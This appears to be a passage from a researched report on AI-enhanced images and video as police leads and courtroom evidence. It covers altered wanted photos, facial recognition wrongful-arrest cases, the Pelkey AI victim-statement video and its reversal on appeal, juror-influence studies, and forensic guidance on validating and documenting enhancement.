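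Police in Auckland, New Zealand, made a similar mistake in September 2026 with a photograph of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered. A staff member thought the guitar looked "too blurry" and used AI to improve the image. The software put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on a Fender worth 4,299 New Zealand dollars. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), which relies on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, says that commenters mocked the police for overvaluing a cheap instrument. They had reasonably taken the false logo as evidence of the guitar's brand.

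In League City, Texas, officers used a design program's AI features to sharpen a blurry booking photograph of a theft suspect and then released it, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*. Police had the woman in custody and could presumably have photographed her again. Shay (2026), in *League City police to review policies*, reports that the department will retrain its jail staff to take clear pictures.

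### The search for Charlie Kirk's killer

Police can't take a new picture of a suspect they haven't identified. On 10 September 2025, someone shot and killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI released two photographs of a "person of interest" from a stairwell security camera. X users asked Grok to enhance them, as others did four months later with images of the masked agent in Minneapolis.

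One of the results reached the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah, which posted it on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". The office had not announced that it had enhanced any image itself, and the picture carried a Grok watermark, according to PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter*. FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* compared the post with the FBI's photographs. Grok had distorted the American flag on the man's shirt and added a watch to his left wrist that none of the FBI's pictures showed. Another AI version in circulation turned his white shoelaces black.

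More than 1,000 people shared the sheriff's post. The office later added a note that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced and might distort glasses, shirt designs and skin, but it didn't mention that the face itself might be wrong. When a commenter asked why the post was still up, the office replied that government agencies were strongly discouraged from deleting posts. Keeping a record is a fair reason to archive the picture, but the office could have archived it and posted the FBI's photograph in its place.

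On 12 September the authorities released a booking photograph of Tyler Robinson, the man they accused of the killing. People on TikTok and X compared it with the Grok images, found that the mouth, chin and nose differed, and concluded that police had the wrong man. The Present Age's *Computer, Enhance* says CBS News found 10 posts with faces that Grok had generated before Robinson's name became public.

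Jim Bueermann, a former police chief in Redlands, California, told FOX 13 News that the sheriff probably had an obligation to delete the picture. He worried that a false face could bring in tips about the wrong people and discourage a caller who knows the right man but sees that his chin doesn't match. He rejected the comparison with a police sketch, which people don't mistake for a photograph.

Other agencies have kept using AI in public appeals, and some have changed their minds. In August 2026 police in Sandy Springs, Georgia, published a store-camera still of a wanted man alongside a version restored by an image-enhancement company, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Do you recognize him?* (2026). Showing both lets viewers see how little the camera recorded, though they will probably remember the sharper face. Weston (2026) reports in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial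 intelligence* that in September the sheriff of Martin County, North Carolina, withdrew an AI-altered image connected to a break-in at a motor speedway and ended the practice.

### From a blurred plate to a search warrant

Thousands of people could check the Westbrook and Utah pictures against the originals, but an enhancement on a detective's computer may have only one viewer. Resch is concerned that software could supply the name or number that starts an investigation and then be left out of the record. Lawyers call the older form of this practice "parallel construction", in which agents get a secret tip, arrange an ordinary traffic stop, and begin the official account with the stop.

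In a hypothetical case, a camera films a silver hatchback leaving a shop robbery at night, but the number plate is too blurred to read. A detective runs the frame through enhancement software, which produces a sharp plate reading ABC-123. The registration database lists the owner as a man who drives a silver hatchback. The detective puts his photograph in a lineup, and the shop assistant picks him. A judge then signs a search warrant, and officers find a dark hooded top like the robber's.

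| Step | What the police file may show | What would reveal the enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Police collect the video | "Officers recovered footage" | The original file, in which nobody can read the plate |
| Software draws ABC-123 | Nothing | The enhanced frame, the program's name and settings, and any discarded results |
| The detective looks up the plate | The owner's name and address | The time of the search, compared with the time the software saved its file |
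| The shop assistant views the lineup | "The witness identified the suspect" | A note of why the owner's photograph was in it |
| The detective applies for a warrant | "I observed the plate ABC-123" | A sentence telling the judge that software produced the number |

Every entry in the middle column could be true except the last, and even there the detective may sincerely believe he read the plate. A defence lawyer who receives only the file sees a plate, an owner, an identification and a hooded top. The best clue is the gap between the first and third rows, where an officer suddenly knows something the video doesn't show. Resch suggests looking for file names containing words such as "upscale" and asking what software police used at each step, since a request for "all reports" won't reveal a step that nobody wrote down.

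If the lawyer finds it, they can challenge the warrant under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The defence must show that the officer made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, and many courts treat a reckless omission the same way. The judge then removes the false statement, adds what the officer left out, and decides whether the corrected affidavit still shows probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe a search or arrest is justified. In this example, the evidence about the owner's car and the lineup would remain, so the warrant might be upheld.

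Resch's scenario is hypothetical, and nobody can count enhancements that were never recorded, but courts have already seen cases in which police did not disclose their use of facial recognition. In a Cleveland murder case, police used a Clearview AI search that returned photographs of several people. The detective's affidavit omitted the software and stated that police had "received an identification" of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief supporting the defence. The trial judge compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant and threw out the evidence from Tolbert's home, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio. In Louisiana, a warrant affidavit against Quran Reid also omitted the software behind his misidentification,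 according to Techdirt's *Facial Recognition Tech Again Fingers The Wrong Person For The Job* (2023).

Disclosing that police used AI can affect a judge's decision even when no image is involved. In November 2026 an Arizona judge released a man accused of drink-driving after it emerged that the arresting officer had used AI in his report, though the case may return to court, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

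### How much can later checking fix?

Police in Goodyear, Arizona, make a reasonable case for using AI images as leads. They generate lifelike composites from witnesses' descriptions, and say that these attract more public engagement and are investigative tools, not grounds for arrest, according to *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects*. The same argument applies to an enhanced video frame, although the frame starts from a recording instead of a memory. A lead takes little effort to produce and doesn't have to be right very often, because officers can check it before anyone goes to jail.

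A detective can check an enhanced number plate in a few minutes by looking up whether it belongs to the kind of car used in the crime, and this can be very effective. Suppose a robber drove a silver hatchback, one car in 50 is a silver hatchback, and the software gets the whole plate right 11 per cent of the time, roughly what the earlier experiments implied for plates 25 pixels wide. Out of 1,000 enhanced plates, 110 are right and lead to the robber's car. The other 890 lead to other people's cars, assuming that every wrong number is in use, and about 18 of those are silver hatchbacks. So when the lookup finds a silver hatchback, it is the right car in 110 of 128 cases, or 86 per cent.

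The calculation works because the car's shape and colour were visible in the original video and the software played no part in the match. The calculation also assumes a single attempt. If a detective tries ten settings and gets ten different wrong plates, the chance that at least one belongs to a silver hatchback rises from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. If the file contains only the matching plate, the match looks like a success on the first try, so the discarded results matter as much as the one the detective kept.

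A lineup is a weak check on a facial recognition match. The software looks for people who resemble the person in the picture, so an innocent person it selects will probably look more like the culprit than the others in the lineup do, and the witness may choose that person for that reason alone. Detroit police ran gas station video through facial recognition and then put a file photograph of Porcha Woodruff in a lineup. The victim of a carjacking chose her, and prosecutors later dropped the case against her.

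If police publish an AI-sharpened image of a robber's face and a witness sees it on Facebook, the witness may remember the invented chin instead of the real one. If a detective then uses the same image in a facial recognition search, the software and the witness will seem to identify the suspect independently, even though both are matching him to the same picture. Holding a lineup before publishing the image would avoid part of the problem, but the witness could still pick a suspect who merely looks like the robber.

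Officers also have to consider evidence that contradicts the lead. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest for an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes how facial recognition software falsely matched him to a grainy image and a witness then picked him from a lineup. Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that police had already searched a licence-plate-reader database, and that the results suggested his vehicles were not in the county around the time of the incident. It also alleges that the warrant application did not tell the judge about these results, the poor quality of the image, or the physical differences between Dillon and the suspect.

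### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky considered an arrest allegedly based only on a facial recognition match. Alain Vizcay Osorio had gone to jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank, and he sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges in his complaint that the department's policy allowed officers to use facial recognition only to generate leads.

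In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. He also found good reason to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had given "a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge rejected Kilmer's claim to qualified immunity, which protects officials from many lawsuits, but only for this stage of the case. No court has yet decided whether Osorio's account is true.

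The reported ruling concerned facial recognition, not image enhancement, but its reasoning could extend to a plate or face drawn by software. In the robbery example, the plate number ABC-123 is also an uncorroborated conclusion until someone checks the car, and a judge who reads "I observed the plate" isn't told that software drew it.

In Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer, a judge ruled in August 2025 that her lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The victim had picked her from the lineup, and the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out. A lineup identification might likewise appear to corroborate an AI-enhanced face, even if the enhanced face had largely produced the identification. To judge how independent the two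 were, a court would need to know which image the detective used to choose the suspect, and whether the witness had seen it before the lineup.

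## The AI video of Christopher Pelkey and the effect of labelled images

The altered police pictures misled people partly because nobody had labelled them, but a label may not be enough. On 1 May 2025, an Arizona judge watched a video in which an AI likeness of a dead man, Christopher Pelkey, began by explaining that software had made it. The judge praised the video as he passed sentence, and in September 2026 an appeals court threw out the sentence because of the video.

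### A script for a dead man

On 13 November 2021 Christopher Pelkey and Gabriel Horcasitas were stopped at a red light. According to The Copper Courier, Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's car, and Horcasitas shot him. The docket of the Arizona Court of Appeals' *State v. Horcasitas* (2026) lists trials in the spring of 2023 and in March 2025. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal opinion at length, says the first guilty verdicts were set aside because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. The second jury rejected a claim of self-defence and convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter.

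Before sentencing, Arizona lets victims' families address the judge in any digital format. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, struggled to write her own statement and decided to write one for her brother too. She and her husband, who works in tech, used Pelkey's picture and a copy of his voice to make a video in which his likeness spoke her script. She wanted "to humanize Chris and to make a judge feel", as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An AI-generated video of a dead victim was used*.

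WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot* reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey and that the video came last. The AI figure introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" and thanked the people who had come. It told Horcasitas that in another life they probably could have been friends, and that it believed in forgiveness. The family also included real footage of Pelkey. But the script partly weakened the AI label by having the figure call the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, in contrast to his portrayal in the courtroom.

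The judge, Todd Lang, said, "I loved that AI." He called the message genuine and said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" matched the character he had heard about that day. A longer extract in PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) shows that he had not forgotten who wrote the words. He told the family that they had let Chris speak from his heart "as you saw it". Yet his next remark was "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Lang was inferring a dead man's wishes from a request that the man's sister had left out of the script, even though the family had asked for the maximum themselves.

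Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter. Prosecutors had asked for nine and the defence for seven. Because the state had alleged no aggravating factors, 10.5 years was the longest term available. Horcasitas also received more than two years for endangerment, but Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reports that Lang let him serve both terms at the same time, while the state had wanted one after the other. His total sentence was therefore shorter than the state had requested, which makes it hard to say how the video affected the judge. It may have made Pelkey more likeable and so lengthened the manslaughter term, or its message of forgiveness may have persuaded Lang to let the terms overlap.

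### Why the disclosure did not save the video

Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal within hours. Horcasitas argued that relying on the video had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said a lifelike recreation gave imagined words an "authority and authenticity" that had affected the judge. Because he had not objected at the hearing, he had to show fundamental error, meaning one serious enough to deny him a fair hearing.

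The state replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother and believed he would have said these things, and because the script fitted a statement Pelkey had written himself, which his brother read in court. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that the state and the family also said the video was clearly credited to Wales and no different from other videos families show at sentencing.

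On 30 September 2026 three judges upheld the conviction and ordered a new sentencing. They compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, which the sentencing court had seen in *State v. Rose*, an earlier death-penalty case. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what was allowed, but they recorded a real moment. The AI video, the judges wrote, "does not reflect actual events" and came from the "imaginings of the victim's sister". They said it also erased "the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a dead man would have said and his own voice, and that "[n]o disclaimer could cure that error".

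Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, writes that the court found the video carried "undue emotional weight", but that phrase was Horcasitas's, and the court's main ground was reliability. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, identifies the problem as attribution, since the video presented Wales's ideas as coming directly from her brother. The difference matters because real footage can be just as moving, and the court did not object to the real footage in this video.

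The court was right about attribution, but its statement about disclaimers went further than this case required. The judges pointed out that the figure in this video had contradicted its own disclaimer. They did not have to rule on a video that kept reminding viewers that a sister wrote every word. They also admitted that they could not tell from the record exactly how the video had affected the sentence, only that it had played a role. Wales told Gault that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, although Bot Mutiny notes that the opinion quotes several references to it.

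The opinion is published, so, unlike the *Puloka* order, it binds trial judges in its state. Early October reports gave no date for the new sentencing and mentioned no request for further review. Gault reports that Lang will preside again and that Wales is ready to read her brother's script aloud herself.

### An avatar and an enhanced recording

Pelkey's likeness was openly synthetic. Nobody offered it to prove who fired or why, and no jury saw it. Courts also relax the rules of evidence at sentencing, so a judge can consider much that a jury would never hear. An enhanced recording used at trial would face stricter rules, but it has a better claim to be evidence because it starts from a real recording.

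A label is probably less useful on an enhanced recording, though. Anyone watching the Arizona video knew that Pelkey was dead and could tell the old footage from the talking figure, as the appeal judges did. Nobody can see which parts of an enhanced frame were recorded and which were generated, so jurors who read the caption "AI-enhanced" learn that some of the picture may be false, but not whether that includes the pistol.

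At the time of the sentencing, some lawyers expected the judge to be able to handle the video's emotional effect. ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* reports law professor Gary Marchant's view that the video's value outweighed the prejudice. Jules Epstein, a law professor at Temple University, told the Inquirer that an experienced judge should be able to separate the emotion from the message, but that the analysis would be very different with a jury. Research on judges only partly supports his assumption. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave judges written cases, some containing information they were legally required to disregard. The judges managed to disregard it in some cases, such as when they assessed a search without considering what the police had found, but in others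 it changed their decisions.

### Slow motion and apparent intent

A video can change a viewer's judgement even if nothing in it is false. *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) opens with a Philadelphia murder case in which a robber shot a police officer. The jury saw surveillance footage of the shooting in slow motion, found that the killing was premeditated and sentenced the man to death. His lawyers argued on appeal that the slow version created a false impression of premeditation. The court disagreed because the jurors had also seen the footage at normal speed and the slow version showed how much time had really passed.

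The researchers tested whether those safeguards work. In four experiments with 1,610 participants, they showed people footage of either a real killing or violent tackles from professional American football, at normal speed or slowed down. People who saw the slow version were more likely to think the act was intentional, partly because they felt the man had had more time to think. This happened even when they knew how many seconds had passed. In four more experiments with 2,737 participants, some people watched both versions, which made the effect smaller but did not remove it.

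The researchers estimated that slow motion would roughly quadruple the odds of a jury starting its deliberations unanimous for first-degree murder. A fairly small change in individual opinions is enough to do this. Suppose that 76 per cent of people favour that verdict after the normal version and 85 per cent after the slow one, and that jurors make up their minds independently. The chance that all twelve agree is then

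0.76¹² = 0.037 at normal speed

0.85¹² = 0.142 in slow motion

Real jurors also hear witnesses and lawyers and then argue with one another, which could shrink or enlarge the difference. The experiments also can't show which speed leads to the right answer, because nobody knows for certain what the man in the footage intended. Viewers at normal speed may miss a deliberate movement. But the results weaken the argument, which courts have often accepted for enhanced images, that jurors who also see the original can correct for the enhanced version's effect on them.

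### When viewers know the picture is artificial

Lawyers used computer animations long before generative AI, and jurors could see that these were drawings. In *Computer-Animated Displays and the Jury*, Kassin and Dunn (1997) asked mock jurors to decide whether a man had fallen from a building by accident or jumped. The best clue was how far from the wall he had landed. When an animation matched that distance, more jurors reached the verdict the distance supported, but when one side's animation contradicted it, they tended to follow the animation.

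The effect doesn't always appear. In *The Jury Persuaded (and Not)* (2006), Dunn, Salovey and Feigenson found that an animation influenced mock jurors in a case about a plane crash but not in one about a car crash. Jurors may have relied less on the car crash animation because they already knew how cars behave. If so, they might rely on enhanced video more than on either animation, since few jurors know how a compressed smudge should look after a model sharpens it.

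Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) studied a situation closer to the Arizona case in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, several hundred people watched a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some first read a general warning about deepfakes, while others read that this particular video was fake. The specific warning worked better, but many participants still used the confession when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. Lang's remarks fit this pattern, although one judge's comments from the bench are much weaker evidence than an experiment.

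None of these experiments used an enhanced recording. A direct test would need a blurred recording of a staged scene in which a man holds a phone, and an enhanced copy in which a model has turned the phone into a pistol. One group of mock jurors would see only the original. Other groups would see the enhanced copy without a label, with a label, or with both a label and the original. If 30 per cent of the first group thought the man was armed and 40 per cent of a labelled group did, the enhanced copy would have raised the share by ten percentage points despite the label. Reliably detecting a difference that large would take about 356 people per group (at the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power), which is affordable for an online study.

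### A warning or no picture at all

Judges who admit a doubtful exhibit usually instruct jurors on how to use it, and can later tell them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies of instructions to disregard evidence, with 8,474 participants. The inadmissible evidence still shifted verdicts towards the side it favoured, though jurors seemed to comply better when the judge gave a reason. The fact that software can draw objects that were not there is a better reason than most, so a careful instruction about an enhanced image might work better than an ordinary one.

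A warning would probably leave some of the image's influence in place, and how much that matters depends on the exhibit. Excluding a brightened frame to avoid a small distortion could deprive the jury of useful evidence, whereas any remaining influence from an invented pistol is error. When nobody knows whether the added clarity is real and the original can be played, exclusion looks like the better choice under Rule 403. The experiments don't justify excluding every image that software has made clearer. Kassin and Dunn's accurate animation improved people's verdicts, but someone had first checked it against the physical evidence.

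Courts also lose less by excluding such images than it may seem, because a witness can often give the same interpretation in words. Epstein suggested that victims' families tell the judge what the dead person might have said, and Wales now plans to do so. At a trial, an analyst can play the blurred clip, point to the dark pixels beside the man's hand and say that she thinks they are a gun. The other side can then ask her why she thinks so.

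## What forensic bodies tell examiners to do

An analyst who plays a blurred clip for jurors and tells them what she sees in it has usually followed written guidance from professional bodies. In the United States, most of this guidance is voluntary. SWGDE writes its documents by consensus and gives no warranty for them. Courts don't have to follow them, but a lawyer can ask a witness why she departed from one. The American guidance mostly urges caution with generative tools and does not forbid them.

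### Three sentences on machine learning

SWGDE issued its current guidance on resizing images in September 2022 and relisted the same version in December 2025. It covers interpolation for casework and for court. For a small object, such as a weapon in someone's hand, SWGDE suggests nearest neighbour interpolation, because the visible blocks make it harder to overestimate how much detail the camera recorded. Bilinear or bicubic interpolation may suit larger objects better, since both keep edges smooth. The guidance advises examiners to enlarge by even steps such as 200 per cent, so that the software doesn't split recorded pixels, and to take care above a factor of four.

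SWGDE also recommends choosing the magnification before the hearing, which might have prevented the Rittenhouse prosecutors' argument over pinch-to-zoom. Even ordinary enlargement can make an image harder to read if nobody checks the result. In *Rodd v. Raritan Radiologic Associates*, a 2004 New Jersey case, the trial court let jurors see greatly enlarged medical films. Experts on both sides struggled to interpret them, and details that were sharp in the originals looked blurred.

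SWGDE's three-sentence passage on machine learning notes that media producers often use such methods, and advises examiners to "be cautious when utilizing novel interpolation methods" because the processing can be hard to identify and repeat. In *Puloka*, Fredericks fairly cited this warning on whether anyone could reproduce the Topaz enhancement. The passage doesn't ban these methods or mention invented detail, so a lawyer who cites it as proof that AI-enhanced images are inaccurate overstates it.

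Elsewhere in the document, SWGDE treats machine learning as a kind of interpolation and says that an enlarged image won't contain data that was not derived from the original. That is true of bicubic enlargement but not of enlargement by a model trained on other people's photographs. An examiner defending a generative image could quote SWGDE's statement, and the opposing lawyer should be ready for it.

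### Video guidance that leaves out leads

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* (March 2024 edition, replaced in December 2025) tells analysts to work on a copy and to record the order and settings of every process. It doesn't cover video that police process strictly for an "investigative lead", such as a wanted poster. SWGDE defines a lead as information that should not be the sole basis for a charge or be presented in court.

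This exclusion covers most of the police incidents described earlier, including the sheriff's post during the search for Charlie Kirk's killer. It makes some sense, because officers chasing a suspect can't wait for a second analyst to review every frame. But a lead can turn into evidence, as the plate in the hypothetical search warrant did, and by then nobody may have kept the records SWGDE expects for casework.

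### Neural networks for sound

SWGDE is more relaxed about machine learning in audio. Its *Best Practices for Enhancement of Digital Audio* (version 2.0, August 2025) includes a table of common faults, which lists "deep learning filters (trained neural networks)" among the suggested remedies for wind, rustling clothes, broadband noise and overlapping sounds. SWGDE added that phrase in a 2024 draft.

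The difference is partly justified. Many noise filters work by turning down each frequency band from moment to moment. If a band has a strength of 10 and the filter multiplies it by 0.3, the output is 3 and the filter has removed 7. SWGDE tells examiners to review this residue, and a listener may notice that the filter removed some speech along with the noise. A filter limited to multipliers between 0 and 1 also can't add sound to a band that had none, but it can still change what a witness seems to say. If it mistakes the short burst at the end of "can't" for a click and removes it, the jury may hear "can".

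Other neural networks replace damaged speech with newly generated speech, so listening to the residue is not enough to check them. SWGDE's phrase does not distinguish between the two types. The table is stricter about gaps, where the recording has lost the sound altogether. SWGDE lists no remedy for these and tells the examiner to note where each gap is and how long it lasts. The same rule would suit an image in which a face covers only a dozen pixels.

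SWGDE also wants examiners to test unpublished algorithms before using them and to compare the result with the unprocessed recording. Repeated results need only be "perceptually consistent", which presumably means they sound alike even if the files differ. A model that uses new random numbers each time it runs could meet that requirement.

SWGDE's admissibility guidance of November 2025 offers less on enhancement. It defines enhancement broadly enough to include generative processing. The section on legal support lists three decisions, from 1996, 2006 and 2022, but omits *Puloka*, decided twenty months before the guidance. In the 2022 case, *United States v. Fisher*, a federal court in Montana admitted enhanced stills as duplicates because they accurately reproduced the original. The three academic works listed in support of enhancement are mainly about detecting forged images, so they would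 be little use to an examiner when a lawyer asks for the error rate of a deblurring filter.

### OSAC and ASTM on searching for a face

The US standards institute, NIST, runs the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), which promotes standards for forensic work. In January 2026, OSAC's short paper for NIST, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition*, warned people who run facial recognition searches or compare faces about the risks of generative tools, but the paper is not a standard.

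Most of the demonstrations use GFP-GAN, a program that restores damaged faces using a model trained on portraits. In three of them, badly degraded faces come out so distorted that anyone would notice. Another result looks convincing but may not show the person's real features. In the most useful example, a search with the original frame from a CCTV camera returned the right person's booking photograph, though with a low score. After software had enlarged and sharpened the frame, the search no longer returned that photograph. The processing had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the mouth and eyes.

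A handful of chosen examples can't establish an error rate, but the CCTV search shows a problem that investigators would never notice, because nobody told them whose photograph was missing from the list. OSAC also warns that processing can give the wrong people high scores and move them up the list, and that a model's training data can affect the apparent race or age of the face it generates.

OSAC advises "extreme caution" with the tools rather than forbidding them, and says that any decision about whether a candidate is a possible match must rest on a comparison with the original image. This keeps an examiner from relying on details the software invented, but the search has already used those details to select the candidates. Suppose a search with a sharpened face returns 20 people, none of them the culprit, and the original is clear enough to rule out 90 per cent of strangers. On average,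 the comparison will fail to rule out two of the 20. The real number will probably be higher, since the software picked all 20 for their resemblance to the sharpened face.

The rule about the original also appears in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Image Processing to Improve Automated Facial Recognition Search Performance* (2024), which OSAC cites. ASTM International publishes voluntary technical standards for many industries. This one covers only preparing a "probe", the image a user submits to a search. It allows manual processing of poor images but includes a warning that the effect varies between systems and may make the results worse. In an ASTM announcement (2024), member Lora Sims said all processing should be minimal.

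ASTM's *Standard Guide for Forensic Digital Image Processing* (2021), which OSAC also cites, covers images for use in court. The examiner must preserve the original, document the steps well enough for a comparably trained person to follow them, and present the result as a processed copy. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines*, in force since 2016, set nearly the same conditions. A generative enhancement could meet all of them if it were fully logged and honestly labelled. ASTM also tells examiners to avoid artefacts that add misleading information. This is much harder to satisfy, because an examiner would need to see the real hand to know whether a sharpened image of it is misleading.

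### Britain, Europe and a toolmaker

England and Wales give their guidance more legal force. Under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021, a court may consider a failure to follow the regulator's code, which requires laboratories to validate their methods. An examiner who used an untested program could be questioned about compliance with the code as well as about the image. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) publishes best-practice manuals, including one on image and video enhancement, but like SWGDE's documents, these are guidance for laboratories.

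In *Essential Concepts and Principles for the Use of Video Evidence*, Jerian recommends the guidelines of all these bodies, but his position is stricter than the American one. He argues that any forensic image should be repeatable and explainable, and that nobody should offer an AI-enhanced image as evidence because even experts can't explain how a deep neural network reached its output. He applies this to noise removal as well as to faces and number plates, whereas SWGDE accepts neural networks for removing noise from sound. He would allow AI to analyse video, for instance to search a database of faces, if its performance is known, an expert makes the final decision, and safeguards keep the software from swaying the expert too much.

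Jerian's company sells conventional enhancement software, so a rule against AI enhancement would keep out competitors such as Topaz. His exception for analysis would also allow his own plate reader, DeepPlate. That doesn't make him wrong, but explainability is a weaker ground for exclusion than accuracy. An unexplainable method with a measured error rate of 1 per cent on similar footage would be better evidence than a fully explained method that nobody has tested.

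### A blurred plate, step by step

The American guidance and Jerian's agree on most of the practical steps. Suppose a camera films a van leaving a burgled warehouse, and motion has blurred the van's seven-character plate.

The examiner first writes down the question, which is what characters are on the plate. Jerian advises against accepting a vague request to improve the quality, because processing that clarifies a plate often spoils the rest of the picture. The examiner then asks for the file exactly as the recorder stored it. Amped Software describes a case in which a witness enhanced photographs with AI before giving them to analysts. The analysts obtained the originals and enhanced them by conventional methods. Their results looked worse than the witness's, and the prosecutor doubted the analysts' skill.

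Next she computes a hash of the original, a short string of characters that depends on every bit in the file. She makes a working copy and checks that its hash is identical, which shows that the file was copied correctly. If the file needs converting, she keeps the original frames and timing. Jerian describes a police officer who faced charges for throwing an arrested person against a wall. The officer had behaved properly, but a faulty conversion had changed the playback speed during those moments.

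SWGDE's video guidance recommends correcting faults in the file first, such as a wrong aspect ratio, then faults of the camera, such as poor focus, and only then working on local detail. For this plate the main tool is a filter that reverses a known blur. Suppose the van moved so that each recorded value is the average of two neighbouring ones:

| Original row | Recorded row |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 200, 200, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 200, 100, 0 |
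| 0, 200, 0, 200, 0, 200 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |

The recording keeps a softened version of the wide stripe, which a filter can bring closer to the original. The narrow stripes leave the same record as plain grey, so no filter can distinguish the two. SWGDE says that restoration cannot replace information the recording has totally lost. It also tells lawyers to expect the question of whether the software has modelled the degradation accurately. If the examiner assumes a blur of four pixels when the true blur is two, the filter may add false edges.

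She logs each step as she goes:

| Step | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Copy | File name, size and matching hashes |
| Select | Frames 412 to 427 |
| Average | 16 frames, aligned on the corners of the plate |
| Deblur | Horizontal movement, two pixels |
| Enlarge | Bicubic, 400 per cent |
| Software | Program, version and saved project file |

A second examiner then repeats the work from the original file, which will expose a setting the first examiner forgot or misreported. The second examiner should also read the plate before learning what the first one read or which van the police suspect. SWGDE asks laboratories to seek an independent review by someone with comparable training and to decide beforehand how to handle a disagreement. Forensic Magazine's *How To* also recommends ending with a technical review.

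For court, the examiner shows the source and the result side by side at the same size, enlarging the source with nearest-neighbour interpolation so that jurors can see how few pixels it has. One crime laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Video Results* (2024) requires a video that begins with the final result and works backwards to the original. This order shows jurors where the result came from, but showing the original first would keep the clear version from influencing how they interpret the blurred one.

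Finally, the examiner states what she could not determine. On a license plate, for example, five characters may be legible, while the sixth is either 8 or B and the seventh could be any of 36 letters and digits. That leaves 2 × 36 = 72 possible plates. SWGDE accepts that "inconclusive" may be the only appropriate answer to some questions, and its image guidance says that examiners should report an inability to form an opinion.

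A generative program would probably fill in both doubtful characters. Jerian, writing for Amped Software, describes testing this on a car he had photographed from far away. ChatGPT refused to sharpen the plate. Google's Gemini returned a sharp one, but a clearer photograph of the same car showed a different number. Gemini had also put a digit among the first two characters, where Italian plates have only letters. A model that followed the format would have made the same kind of mistake without that clue.

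### What validation would take

A laboratory should validate a generative program before using it on casework, by measuring whether it is accurate enough for a stated task. SWGDE's *Artificial Intelligence Trends in Video Analysis*, a 2021 overview that takes no position for or against AI, outlines how to do this. It mainly concerns software that recognizes faces, license plates and objects, but the same requirements make sense for enhancement. The laboratory should test the program on reference data with known answers, count false positives and false negatives, and track versions. SWGDE adds that access to the training images may help, because they strongly affect the results.

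The number of tests grows quickly. Suppose the laboratory wants to be 95 per cent confident that the program gets fewer than one plate in 100 wrong. It would need 299 test plates without a single error, because a program that failed on exactly 1 per cent would still pass 299 tests in a row about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

That covers one kind of recording. Testing three plate sizes, two levels of light and two levels of compression means 12 combinations, or 3,588 plates, none of which can appear in the training images. Judging by the experiments described earlier, no current program would come close to passing on very small plates, so a laboratory would have to refuse those cases or report a much higher error rate.

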